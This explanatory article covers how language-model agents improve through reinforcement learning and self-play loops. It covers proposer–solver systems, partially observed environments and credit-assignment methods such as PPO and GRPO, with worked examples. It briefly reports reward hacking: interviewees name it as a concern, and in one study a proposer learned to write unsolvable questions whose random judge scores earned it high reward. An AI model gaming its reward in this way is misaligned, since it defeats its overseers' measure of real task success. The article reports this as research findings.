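# How language models improve their own strategy by reinforcement learning in interactive, partially observed environments

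## What does it mean for a language model to improve its own strategy?

A language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Developers train the model on a large body of writing, then adjust it to reply usefully to prompts. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a score, and an algorithm changes the program to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers now use this method on language models. They let a model take many actions in a row, such as guessing a word, opening a web page or querying a calendar, and train it on the scores of its own attempts. After enough rounds, the model may act in ways that nobody demonstrated to it. Researchers call this self-evolution, or say that the model improves its own strategy. It is hardest when the model starts without information it needs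 and has to act to find it.

### From an attempt to changed weights

The word game Wordle is a small example of the whole loop. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) uses it to introduce OpenEnv, a common interface between models and training environments. The environment holds a hidden target word. The model submits a five-letter guess, the environment marks each letter as correct, misplaced or absent, and the model guesses again until it finds the word or uses all six guesses. Suppose the model then receives an outcome reward, a single score given at the end of the game for success or failure. The training program uses that score to change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its probabilities, and the updated model plays the next games.

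The rule that gives each possible next action a probability is the policy, and here the policy is the language model itself. The full record of one attempt, with its observations, reasoning, actions and reward, is a trajectory, or rollout. Xi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *AgentGym*, spell out how the two fit together. AgentGym is a collection of 14 environments, Wordle among them, in which a model writes a thought, takes an action and receives an observation, over and over. Each thought and action depends on everything earlier in the attempt, so the probability of a whole trajectory τ under the policy π is a product over its turns:

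π(τ) = Πₜ π(thoughtₜ | history before t) × π(actionₜ | history before t, thoughtₜ)

The environment's replies appear in this product only as part of the history. Training can change what the model does after a given reply and also which replies it receives, since those depend on its actions.

To improve the policy, Xi and colleagues let the current model attempt many tasks, give each trajectory a reward between 0 and 1, and adjust the weights to maximise the average of reward times log-probability. This makes a trajectory with a reward of 1 more probable, while one with a reward of 0 has no effect on the weights. Other algorithms also make poor attempts less probable. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form of the reward, with one amount for completing the task, optional smaller amounts for progress at individual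 steps, and zero otherwise. A pure outcome reward drops the smaller amounts, so a task that takes fifty clicks yields a single reward.

### What the term covers

*A Survey on Self-Evolution of Large Language Models* (Tao, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes self-evolution as a cycle. The model attempts tasks and receives feedback, discards or repairs bad examples, updates itself on what remains, and goes through an evaluation that sets the objective for the next round. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) defines a self-evolving agent more narrowly, as one that modifies its parameters, context, tools or architecture based on its own trajectories or feedback, to perform better in future. The change must persist and alter the policy, and the system must have some means of exploring or learning on its own initiative. This definition excludes ordinary distillation,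 which trains one model on another's outputs, when the training data take no account of the learning agent's experience.

Both surveys describe improvement from experience that the model or agent generates itself, without new human demonstrations. Existing demonstrations can still be used. AgentGym's model begins by imitating 6,130 successful trajectories, because learning everything from scratch in these environments would be extremely inefficient. Xi and colleagues gathered these trajectories from crowdworkers and from strong models such as GPT-4-Turbo. Every round of training reuses the same demonstrations, and the only new data are the model's own attempts.

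Even so, the label covers very different goals. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and argues that terms such as "self-refine", "self-reward" and "self-evolve" blur these goals together. It finds that nearly all of the work improves a system against a fixed outside evaluator while people audit the results, and that very little lets a system rewrite its own standard of success. Reinforcement learning from outcome rewards normally belongs to the first group.

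*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) draws a finer division, into four kinds of change: a system may correct its answer to the task at hand, change something it retains for later tasks, change the procedure that produces its improvements, or change the criterion of success. Training on outcome rewards is the second kind, because it changes the model's weights but does not improve the training algorithm. To show that such training has made a model better at Wordle, a study only needs a fair comparison with the earlier model on words that played no part in development. To show that the improvement procedure has itself improved, researchers must run the earlier and later procedures from the same starting system with the same budget. Only 4 of the 26 studies in the audit that made this claim did so. Whether a gain would recur is a separate question. Of the 90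 studies that described their systems as recursively self-improving, 22% evaluated two or more full reruns of the loop.

### Changing the weights and changing the memory

An agent can also improve without any change to its model's weights. *Reflexion* (2023) stored verbal feedback on past attempts, and *Voyager* (2023) built a library of executable skills. In *Memento-Skills* (2026), the agent repeatedly retrieves a relevant skill from its memory, carries it out with a frozen model, and uses the feedback to revise the skill library. The agent's behaviour changes because the model receives different text, although the weights still map any given text to the same probabilities.

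In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent built on the frozen model Mistral Large stored verdicts on its outcomes and later corrections. Its success rate on a single try reached 2.6 times that of a baseline with a static document store. This approach requires no retraining, and people can read and edit what the agent has stored.

Whether an agent with a frozen model changes its policy when it adds a note to memory depends on what counts as part of the policy. Gao and colleagues include the context, including prompts and memory, so under their definition a new note can change the policy just as new weights can. If the policy is only the language model, the note is simply more input. Both definitions are coherent, but the difference in mechanism still matters in practice. An agent with a frozen model must find the right record at the right moment and then act on it, whereas training builds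 the response into the model.

Training on an experience also does not guarantee that the model can do without the written record of it. *ENGRAM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines training with written records and tests whether the model still needs the records after training. For each skill, it compares the updated model without records to the original model with its records, on held-out examples. It removes the skill's records from retrieval only if the updated model performs close enough to the original and also meets an absolute minimum.

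### What people still supply

The model generates the attempts, but people usually decide which actions are valid, what the agent may observe, when the task is complete and how to score it. OpenEnv leaves all of these decisions to whoever builds the environment. Building environments has become an industry. Barber and Denain, who gathered views from 18 people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories for Epoch AI's newsletter, report typical prices of $200 to $2,000 per task. A simple replica of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee put a faithful copy of a product such as Slack at around $300,000. The interviewees' main worry about quality was reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task.

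A reward can also be wrong by accident. Sergio Paniego, one of OpenEnv's maintainers, trained a model to paint watercolours by writing code. When the rendering or scoring software failed, the attempt received a score of zero, and the training program treated it as a bad painting. The model's experience contained no evidence that the software was at fault, so Paniego had to exclude those attempts from the training data.

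In *Training LLM Agents for Spontaneous, Reward-Free Self-Evolution via World Knowledge Exploration*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) conclude from this dependence that current research on self-evolving agents is "largely an illusion". They argue that the evolution stops without human-designed workflows and rewards. They propose training a model to explore an unfamiliar website and write down what it learns before anyone gives it a task. Once trained, the model does this without any reward. Using its own notes, a Qwen3 model raised its success rate on a set of web-navigation questions from 22.0% to 40.9%.

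During training, however, the reward for a set of notes was how much it improved success on 600 questions with known answers, spread over 20 websites. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also supplied demonstrations. Humans still contributed, but at an earlier stage.

The objection is right that the goal comes from outside the model, as do the setting and the scoring, so "self-evolution" is a generous name for the process. But "illusion" is too strong. AlphaZero, the program that mastered board games by playing against itself, also got its rules and its definition of winning from people, yet it developed its strategy through its own games. A similar claim is defensible for a language model, which may discover for itself how to reach a goal that someone else set. Gao and colleagues concede that evolution without human intervention is still an aspiration.

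Some systems do require less human work. *The Trinity* (2026) cites SPADE, in which one language model designs environments, writes the code that checks them and learns its roles by reinforcement learning. In *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), the tasks are forecasts scored against real events, so no person has to write the answers. This can make training slow, because a round that uses next season's events cannot finish until next season. The paper argues that an agent improves only as far as its environment keeps providing harder tasks, so the limit on self-evolution lies largely outside the agent.

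### Acting on a hidden state

A task's difficulty can depend on how much information the environment gives the agent. The company Turing built Calendar Gym to test agents that schedule meetings with only a limited view of other people's calendars. Agents succeeded about 90% of the time when the instructions named each calendar by its identifier, and about 40% of the time when the same tasks described the calendars in ordinary language and the agents had to work out which calendar each description referred to.

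The standard mathematical description of such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It came out of operations research in the 1960s, and Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, set it out for artificial intelligence with the example of a robot that has a map of an office building but cannot be sure which corridor it is in. A POMDP has these parts:

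- a set of states, the ways the world could be at a given moment;
- a set of actions open to the agent;
- a transition rule T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward R(s, a) for taking an action in a state;
- a set of observations the agent can receive;
- an observation rule O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′.

The agent never sees the state. It sees only observations, and those depend on what it does. What it can keep is a belief: a probability for each possible state, given everything observed so far. After an action a and an observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one b′:

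b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

For each state s′, the sum gives the probability that the action would lead there. The agent multiplies this by the probability that s′ would produce the observation it received. It then divides by the overall probability of that observation so that the new belief adds up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the belief update with a row of four squares, numbered from west to east, with the goal at square 3. The agent starts on one of the other three squares, each with probability 1/3, and can recognise only the goal. When it tries to step east, it moves east with probability 0.9 and west with probability 0.1, unless a wall at either end of the row blocks it. If the agent tries to step east and does not see the goal, the probabilities it assigns to squares 1, 2 and 4 become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. If it tries again and still does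 not see the goal, they become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The agent is now probably at the east end and should go west.

A correctly computed belief contains everything from the past that is relevant to the future, so the agent needs no other memory. Kaelbling and colleagues split the agent into a part that updates the belief and a part that uses it to pick an action. For language models, these two jobs are called belief tracking and action selection. A language model uses the same weights for both, working out what is still possible from the text of the attempt so far and choosing what to do next.

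The POMDP also has no separate category for actions that gather information, and every action can both get something done and reveal something. For example, a robot that crashes into a dead end learns where it is.

### A two-digit code

A code-guessing game small enough to work through by hand has all these parts. The hidden state is a code, an ordered pair of different digits from 1 to 4, which gives 4 × 3 = 12 candidates. An action is a guess of one of the 12. The observation is a pair of counts: how many digits of the guess are in the right place, and how many are in the code but in a different place. The transition rule leaves the code unchanged. The code and the guess together determine the counts, so every probability in the observation rule is 0 or 1. The starting belief gives each candidate a probability of 1/12.

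Suppose the first guess is 12. Each possible answer leaves the candidates below, and the last column gives a good next move.

| Right place, misplaced | Codes still possible | Next guess |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0 | 12 | none, solved |
| 0, 2 | 21 | 21 |
| 1, 0 | 13, 14, 32, 42 | 13 |
| 0, 1 | 23, 24, 31, 41 | 31 |
| 0, 0 | 34, 43 | 34 |

The groups have sizes 1, 1, 4, 4 and 2. A group of size n occurs with probability n/12 and leaves n candidates, so the average number left is (1 + 1 + 16 + 16 + 4)/12 = 38/12, or about 3.2. By symmetry, every other first guess leaves the same average.

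Suppose the answer is one digit in the right place and none misplaced, which had probability 4/12. For the code 13, the formula gives 1 × 1/12 ÷ 4/12 = 1/4. The codes 14, 32 and 42 also get 1/4, and the other eight drop to zero. Guessing 13 next would give a different answer for each of the four remaining codes, so the third guess is certain to be right if the second is wrong. Played this way, the game takes one guess for one code, two for four codes and three for the remaining seven, an average of 2.5. No strategy has a lower average, because at most five codes can be found within two guesses, one with the opening guess and one after each of the four other possible answers.

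Now suppose the model guesses 12 again instead. All four surviving codes give the answer it has already seen, so its belief does not change. This is a blind trial, meaning an action whose result cannot narrow the possibilities, or one that the agent chose without using its earlier observations. A new guess can also be blind. Guessing 21 gives the same answer as 12 with the two counts swapped, because any digit that was in the right place in 12 is misplaced in 21, and vice versa. A player who guesses 12 and then 34 whatever happens is also guessing blind, even if the second guess happens to narrow the possibilities. Here 34 would cut the four codes to two, while 13 would cut them to one.

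The table is a complete strategy, a rule that gives the next action based on everything observed so far. A language model's strategy is stored in its weights, which determine the probabilities of what it writes next after any history, including histories that never came up in training. Improving the strategy means shifting those probabilities so that, for example, after "12: one right, none misplaced" the model tends to guess 13 and seldom guesses 21.

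An outcome reward reflects this difference only indirectly. Suppose a player has three guesses and gets a reward of 1 for finding the code. The strategy in the table gets 1 in every game. A player who ignores the answers and draws each guess at random from all 12 codes gets 1 in about 23% of games, since 1 − (11/12)³ ≈ 0.23. In those games, the reward is the same as for careful elimination.

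## How does this differ from self-improvement on mathematics and search tasks?

A player of the two-digit code game cannot work out the code before the first guess, whereas the prompt of a mathematics problem contains everything needed to find the answer. A problem that can be solved from its prompt alone, and whose answer can be checked, is a static task. Most early self-evolution systems worked on static tasks. *Agent0*, a later system that adds tools, describes its predecessors as typically restricted to "single-round interactions". The early systems' methods are a useful comparison because they make substantial progress without any human-written problems.

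### Proposing problems and solving them

The basic loop has two roles: a proposer writes problems and a solver attempts them. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, gave both roles to one model and used short Python programs as the subject matter. A round has five steps:

1. As proposer, the model looks at a few earlier tasks and writes a new program with an input for it.
2. Python runs the program, and its output completes the task. The system discards programs that crash, use risky packages or give different outputs on two runs.
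3. As solver, the model attempts the task several times.
4. Python checks the answers. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer and a penalty for a wrong one, while the proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeded.
5. The training algorithm updates the model on both sets of rewards.

For example, a program that reverses a list and then drops the first item turns [1, 2, 3] into [2, 1]. The solver may have to predict that output, find an input that produces it, or write the program from examples. If the task is to find an input, [1, 2, 9] is as correct as [1, 2, 3], and Python can confirm this by running the program.

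The proposer's reward keeps the tasks near the limit of what the solver can do. If s is the solver's average success rate on a task, the reward is

r = 1 − s when 0 < s < 1, and r = 0 when s is 0 or 1.

The solver has nothing left to learn from a task it always gets right, and a task it never gets right may be too hard for it. Between those extremes, the formula gives the highest reward for tasks that the solver rarely gets right.

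Zhao and colleagues started the loop with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. Their best 7-billion-parameter (7B) model raised its average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. That was 1.8 points above the best earlier model of its size, which was trained on 57,000 curated problems. Larger models gained more, with increases of 5.7 points at 3B, 10.2 at 7B and 13.2 at 14B.

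Python cannot check the answer to a problem written in ordinary language. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, therefore used a majority vote. Two copies of the same base model take the two roles and train separately. The solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer counts as correct. If p is the share of answers that agree with the majority, the proposer earns

r = 1 − 2 |p − 1/2|,

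less a penalty for writing near-duplicates. A question that splits the answers evenly earns 1, and one with nine answers in agreement earns 0.2. The solver trains only on questions where between three and seven of the ten answers agree.

The preference for an even split follows from the training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each answer's reward with the average for the same question. If every answer earns the same reward, the comparison provides no learning signal. When an answer earns a reward of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the variance of the reward is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 1/2.

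Three rounds raised the average mathematics score of Qwen3-4B-Base by about 6.5 points. But the rule favors questions that divide the solver because they are informative, and on those questions the majority answer may well be wrong. Huang and colleagues compared the majority answers with GPT-4o's and found that 79% matched in the first round but only 63% in the third.

### How long the gains last

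Every model size that Huang and colleagues tested with R-Zero eventually got worse, though larger models improved for longer. A 0.6B model peaked after one round and the 4B model after three. Wrong labels alone do not explain when the decline began. With Gemini as the judge, 71% of the 0.6B model's labels were still correct when it began to decline, while the 4B model kept improving until only 49% of its labels were correct. Huang and colleagues suggest that training only on self-generated data also narrows a model's output and amplifies its biases.

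In the team's next paper, *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) measured how varied the wording of R-Zero's questions was. The diversity score fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. It then recovered, but only because the questions had become much longer, and longer texts contain more distinct word pairs. The questions also became harder, largely because of their length.

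Their remedy, R-Few, brings back a little human data. The proposer sees between zero and five human-written questions as examples each time it writes, and the solver trains on a mixture of human and synthetic questions of middling difficulty. The human questions are a sample from WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000. Average scores over nine tests were:

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
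|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% of the human data | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% of the human data | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, all of the human data | 54.3 | 56.0 |

With R-Few, the variety and length of the questions stayed stable. Yu and colleagues claim only that the method delays the plateau, and they trained their solver for just 100 steps. Some of the gain may come directly from the human questions, since the solver trains on them too.

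By autumn 2026 the decline had become a research subject in itself. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran R-Zero for 15 rounds. Accuracy peaked at round 4 and began its decline at round 9. They argue that the loop runs out of new material, and they measure this by fitting a small language model to the text of one round and testing how well it predicts the next:

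Cₜ = (average cost of round t's text) − (average cost of round t − 1's text)

The cost is the negative log-probability per token, or piece of text, under the model fitted to round t − 1. If that model fits perfectly, Cₜ equals the change in entropy, or spread, between the two rounds plus their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. In the 15-round run, Cₜ reached zero at round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. Wang and colleagues give more weight to novel examples and stop training when Cₜ stays low for two rounds. Cₜ can show that a loop has stopped producing anything new, but a high value does not mean the new material is good, because nonsense is also hard to predict.

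Other recent systems have had similar trouble. *SQL-Zero* (2026), which trains models to turn plain questions into database queries, reports that repeated rounds do not yet add to the first gain. The entropy of its policy fell from 0.34 to about 0.06 by the third turn, but this comes from single runs and may not explain the lack of further gains. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) shows how unguided proposers can pad a question with story text without making the underlying problem harder. Like R-Few, it brings outside help into the loop. It has an outside language model diagnose the solver's errors and then writes new questions around them.

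### Search as the middle case

A search question doesn't contain the fact needed to answer it, so the solver has to look that fact up. *Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026) gives a search engine over Wikipedia to both the proposer, which writes the questions, and the solver, which answers them. The proposer has to support its answer with passages it was given or retrieved, while the solver starts with only the question. If k of the solver's n attempts are right, the proposer's reward for difficulty is (n − k)/(n − 1), except that it is zero if all the attempts succeed or all fail. With five attempts, the reward is 1 if one succeeds and 0.25 if four do.

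Each attempt now involves several rounds of searching and reading, so practice takes a lot of compute. With ordinary GRPO, the proposer would write four questions from each starting prompt and the solver would attempt each one four times, for 20 attempts in all. Yue and colleagues reduce this to six by having the proposer write one question and comparing its reward with those of other questions that need the same number of linked facts.

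Dr. Zero's 3B model answered 32.6% of questions correctly, averaged over seven tests. Search-R1, a search agent trained by reinforcement learning on human-written questions, scored 32.7%. At 7B, Dr. Zero scored 37.2% and Search-R1 scored 38.4%. R-Zero with an added search tool scored only 25.6% at 3B and was especially weak on questions that required several linked facts. But Dr. Zero's scores levelled off quickly. Over three rounds, the 3B model scored 30.4%, 31.9% and 32.6%, while the 7B model rose from 36.6% to 37.2% and then fell to 36.0%.

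Checking the answers is also harder here, because a correct answer may not match the reference word for word. In *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), the same model, with one set of weights, proposes questions, solves them and judges the answers. The proposer receives a higher reward when the judge's scores vary more across attempts at a question. When Sun and colleagues did not train the judge, this reward failed by the third cycle. The proposer had learned to write extremely difficult or unsolvable questions, which the judge scored almost at random. Random scores vary widely, so the proposer received high rewards for questions from which the solver learned nothing.

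Training the judge alongside the other roles largely prevented this, and progress continued for longer before levelling off. In the third round, adding real examples equal to 1% of Search-R1's training data raised the final accuracy further. Versions of Absolute Zero and R-Zero adapted to the same search setting improved for two rounds and stalled in the third.

Search therefore adds hidden information to the loop, but in a mild form. A query does not change Wikipedia. A bad query uses up some time and context space, but the agent can still reach every document it could reach before.

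### Three kinds of task compared

In a household simulator, an agent looking for a mug may have to walk to a cupboard and open it to see what is inside. The table compares this kind of environment with the other two.

| | Mathematics and code | Search questions | Interactive environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the information is | In the prompt | In a fixed set of documents, and partly in the model's memory | In a hidden state that the agent uncovers by acting |
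| Whether actions alter what can be seen later | No | A result may suggest a better query, but every document stays available | Often, because the agent moves, opens things or uses them up |
| Cost of a mistake | Wasted computation | A wasted query | Lost moves, and sometimes a change that the agent cannot undo |
| Length of an attempt | One answer, after reasoning of any length | Usually a few queries | Often dozens of actions |
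| What the final reward can distinguish | A right answer from a wrong one, but not sound reasoning from a lucky slip | A right answer from a wrong one, but not a fact found from a fact remembered | Success from failure, but not good investigation from luck |

These differences undermine two methods that work on static tasks. One is majority voting. If we ask ten copies of a model for the two-digit code before the first guess, most of them may well answer 12. Their agreement comes from a shared habit, so it is no evidence about the code. In a mathematics problem, agreement is at least some evidence that the answer is right, because each copy works from the same complete information.

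The other is using success rates to find tasks of the right difficulty. Random guessing wins the code game about 23% of the time, so Absolute Zero's formula would give the proposer a reward of 0.77 for it, the same as for a programming task with that success rate. The variation in outcomes on the programming task comes from the solver's reasoning, while some of the variation in the game comes from the draw of the code, and we can't tell how much from the success rate alone.

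### One method in three environments

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents through Privileged Retrospective Distillation*, tested a single training method on both interactive and search tasks. The interactive tasks came from ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, which are text simulators of household tasks and science experiments. The search tasks came from SearchQA, a set of questions to answer from Wikipedia. They trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B for ten rounds, with 200 tasks per round and one attempt per task.

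After an attempt, the method gives the same model a set of notes. They contain two earlier attempts at similar tasks, lessons from past successes and failures, a reflection on the attempt, and a record of what happened after each action. With these notes, the model acts as a teacher. It goes back over the actions it took and computes what probabilities it would now give to each token. Training then moves the model without notes towards the teacher's probabilities, by reducing the sum over all action tokens of

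KL( q(· | history, notes) ‖ π(· | history) ),

where q is the model with notes and π is the model without them. The update uses no outcome reward, so this is a relative of the reinforcement learning described earlier. Zhou and colleagues also trained models with GRPO on real rewards for comparison.

Hindsight has a drawback when information is hidden. Suppose the notes reveal that the mug was in the second cupboard. The teacher will favour going straight there, but the model without notes lacks that information. Over many tasks, it can at best match the teacher's average, which means learning where mugs usually are. This is useful, but the model learns little about how to search because the teacher already has the answer.

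The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, or questions answered exactly, averaged over three runs. "With notes" means the original model received notes from past experience while working on the test tasks.

| Environment and model | Original | Original with notes | After self-distillation | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 8B | 62.9 | 65.4 | 76.6 | 75.5 |
| ALFWorld, 14B | 69.3 | 72.0 | 79.6 | 82.6 |
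| ScienceWorld, 8B | 15.6 | 19.6 | 23.4 | not reported |
| ScienceWorld, 14B | 12.9 | 20.5 | 20.6 | not reported |
| SearchQA, 8B | 35.4 | 37.7 | 37.9 | 37.3 |
| SearchQA, 14B | 35.4 | 41.4 | 38.7 | 37.3 |

ALFWorld scores rose unevenly over the rounds. ScienceWorld scores stayed near their starting level before rising, while SearchQA scores barely changed. Continuing to add new experience to the shared notes helped in ALFWorld. After three rounds, the 8B model solved 67.9% of tasks in unfamiliar settings when the notes kept growing, compared with 59.7% when they were frozen after round 1.

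The loop was still unstable when the model acted in an environment. By default, the method freezes the teacher once performance drops. In a single ALFWorld run where the teacher instead kept changing with the student, success reached 80.3% in round 7 and fell to zero by round 10.

The pattern fits the idea that interactive tasks offer more to learn from experience, but SearchQA may simply have had less room for improvement. Limited room does not fully explain the 14B result, because notes raised the original model's score to 41.4% and training captured only about half of that gain. The original model reached 43.6% when it had three tries and could reflect between them, though three tries are an easier test than one. At 8B, training did slightly better than the notes.

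The same thing happened in ScienceWorld, which weakens the case for treating search as a separate kind of task. The trained 14B model gained another 6.1 points when it received notes again, so much of the notes' benefit was still missing after training. How the tasks compare also depends on the measure. For the 8B model, training eliminated about 37% of the original failures in ALFWorld, 9% in ScienceWorld and 4% in SearchQA, so by this measure ScienceWorld looks more like SearchQA than ALFWorld.

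The quality of the notes also differed. In the two simulators, the method selected earlier attempts that the environment had marked as successful. For SearchQA, it kept answers that appeared to be based on the top retrieved passages, and those answers can be wrong. Without good examples, the 8B model's ScienceWorld score fell from 23.4% to 15.1%, slightly below where it had started. However, GRPO learned from the correct answers in SearchQA and still gained only 1.9 points.

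A simpler explanation may be that experience from some tasks can be reused more often. A routine for finding and heating food works for many household tasks. An earlier search on a similar subject may supply a fact for one question and be useless for the next, so it helps as a note but gives training little to generalise. Zhou and colleagues did not test this, and the three environments differ in too many ways for the results to isolate the effect of hidden or changing states. A better test would use one environment and vary only whether the agent could undo its mistakes.

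### A difference of degree

The three kinds of task can also be seen as points on a scale. A POMDP, the standard model of acting on hidden information, includes static tasks as the special case in which the first observation reveals everything. Even the code game resembles search in that guessing does not change the code. A wasted guess matters only because guesses are limited, much as queries would be for a search agent allowed only three. The number of turns does not cleanly separate the tasks either, since Zhou and colleagues allowed 15 in both ScienceWorld and SearchQA.

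Whether information is hidden can also depend on the model. In the tests by Yue and colleagues, the original 7B model answered 40.8% of TriviaQA questions correctly with plain prompting, so those answers were probably already in its weights.

The proposer–solver loop is also starting to be used for long tasks in interactive environments. In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), the proposer explores the environment and writes a task made up of subtasks. The solver attempts the task eight times from the same starting state to show how hard it is. The solver then trains on rewards for individual subtasks, so a failed attempt can still earn some reward. The system discards tasks whose completion it cannot verify.

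Most of the differences look like matters of degree. The exception is information that is in neither the prompt nor the weights, which the model can get only by acting, however long it reasons. Whether methods developed for static tasks work also depends on whether the environment allows repeated attempts and checks on the results. Explorer-Zero can return to the same starting state for every attempt and check each subtask, but an agent that has emailed a real customer cannot take the email back and try a different one.

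## How does a reward at the end change decisions made along the way?

When an environment allows repeated attempts, a training program can collect many final scores, but each score covers a whole attempt. In the two-digit code game with a limit of three guesses, the program records up to three guesses and one reward, either 1 or 0. Credit assignment means working out which guesses earned or lost that reward. The basic training method raises or lowers the probability of every action in an attempt together, without trying to separate good actions from bad ones within that attempt, and relies on averages over many attempts to do so.

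### The gradient over a whole attempt

On a static task, reinforcement learning maximises the average reward for one answer y to a prompt x:

J(θ) = E[ R(x, y) ], with x drawn from a set of prompts and y from the policy π.

Here θ stands for the model's weights. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, set this beside the objective of StarPO, their method for training agents over many turns:

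J(θ) = E[ R(τ) ], with the trajectory τ produced by the policy acting in an environment.

The second average runs over whole attempts, including the replies that the model's own actions bring about.

To increase J, the training program needs its gradient, the direction of change in the weights that raises J fastest. Let aₜ be everything the model writes at turn t, including its reasoning, and hₜ everything in the transcript before that. With the environment's replies included, the earlier formula for the probability of a trajectory becomes

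P(τ) = P(start) × Πₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) × P(replyₜ | hₜ, aₜ).

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The weights appear only in the π terms, so the derivative of every other term is zero, and the gradient becomes

∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) ].

This rule, called REINFORCE, dates from 1992. It requires only the attempts, their scores and the probabilities that the model gave to its own words. It does not use the hidden code or the rules of the game, so the formula holds even when the state is hidden.

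The derivation also gives a reason to train only on the model's own tokens. A transcript of the code game mixes guesses with replies such as "one right, none misplaced", and the software could compute the model's probability for every word. If training included the replies, a win would raise their probability, and a loss with a negative weight would lower it even though the replies were accurate. Training programs therefore mask the environment's tokens, which stay in the history but add nothing to the gradient. *Self-Credit* (2026) keeps a separate count of the tokens that the model generated. StarPO's general formula sums over all tokens in a trajectory, but Wang and colleagues found that masking improved results for a 0.5B model on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets.

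Most methods also subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward, from the actual reward. The difference is called the advantage. Subtracting the baseline makes the gradient estimates less noisy without changing their average. Training then makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

### Learning what to expect

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) estimates the expected reward with a second network, the critic, which is often as large as the policy. The critic reads the transcript so far and predicts the reward still to come, V(hₜ). In its simplest form, the advantage of an action is

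Aₜ = rₜ + V(hₜ₊₁) − V(hₜ),

where rₜ is any reward that arrives at that step.

Suppose the first guess in the code game was 12 and one digit was in the right place, which leaves four codes and two guesses. The model now guesses 13 half the time and repeats 12 the other half, then makes the best possible last guess. As in the earlier example, guessing 13 guarantees a win, while repeating 12 leaves four candidates for the last guess, a 25% chance of winning. A perfect critic would predict 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625 before the second guess. The advantage is +0.375 for guessing 13 and −0.375 for repeating 12.

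The critic thus gives credit for information before the game ends. To do this, it must track which codes are still possible, which is the same belief-tracking problem the policy has.

PPO usually combines these one-step estimates using a setting λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, it uses the formula above. At λ = 1, which Wang and colleagues used, the advantage is the total reward from that point on minus the critic's prediction. If a player repeats 12 and then guesses correctly by luck, the wasted guess now gets an advantage of 1 − 0.625 = +0.375. If the player is unlucky, it gets −0.625. The average is still −0.375, but the estimate from a single game can be misleading.

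PPO also limits how far one batch of attempts can move the policy. It computes the ratio ρ between a token's new probability and its probability when the model wrote it, and maximises the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ).

With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage gets no further push once its probability has risen by 20%.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which appeared earlier as a way of comparing answers to one question, needs no critic. For an agent, the program runs several attempts from the same starting state, so in the code game they all face the same hidden code. The advantage of attempt i is

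Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose four attempts earn 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. The successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure has −0.25 ÷ 0.433 ≈ −0.58. GRPO applies that number to every token the model wrote in the attempt. With 42 as the hidden code, the four attempts might look like this:

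| Attempt | Guesses | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 13, 42 | 1 | +1.73 |
| B | 12, 13, 32 | 0 | −0.58 |
| C | 12, 12, 32 | 0 | −0.58 |
| D | 12, 21, 14 | 0 | −0.58 |

Attempt B made a good second guess, but its next guess ignored the answer, which had ruled out 32. GRPO penalises both guesses equally. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) found many such cases in real training, where steps in failed attempts received a negative advantage despite closely resembling steps in successful ones.

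The group as a whole is more informative. Leaving aside the reasoning text and differences in length, 13 as a second guess receives 1.73 − 0.58 = +1.15 in total, while the blind guesses 12 and 21 receive −0.58 each. The opening guess receives zero because all four attempts opened the same way, so comparing them gives no evidence about it. A lucky last guess of 42 in attempt C would have misleadingly rewarded the repeated 12. Over many groups, however, 13 leads to a win more often than 12 does, so the reward at the end reinforces 13 more on average.

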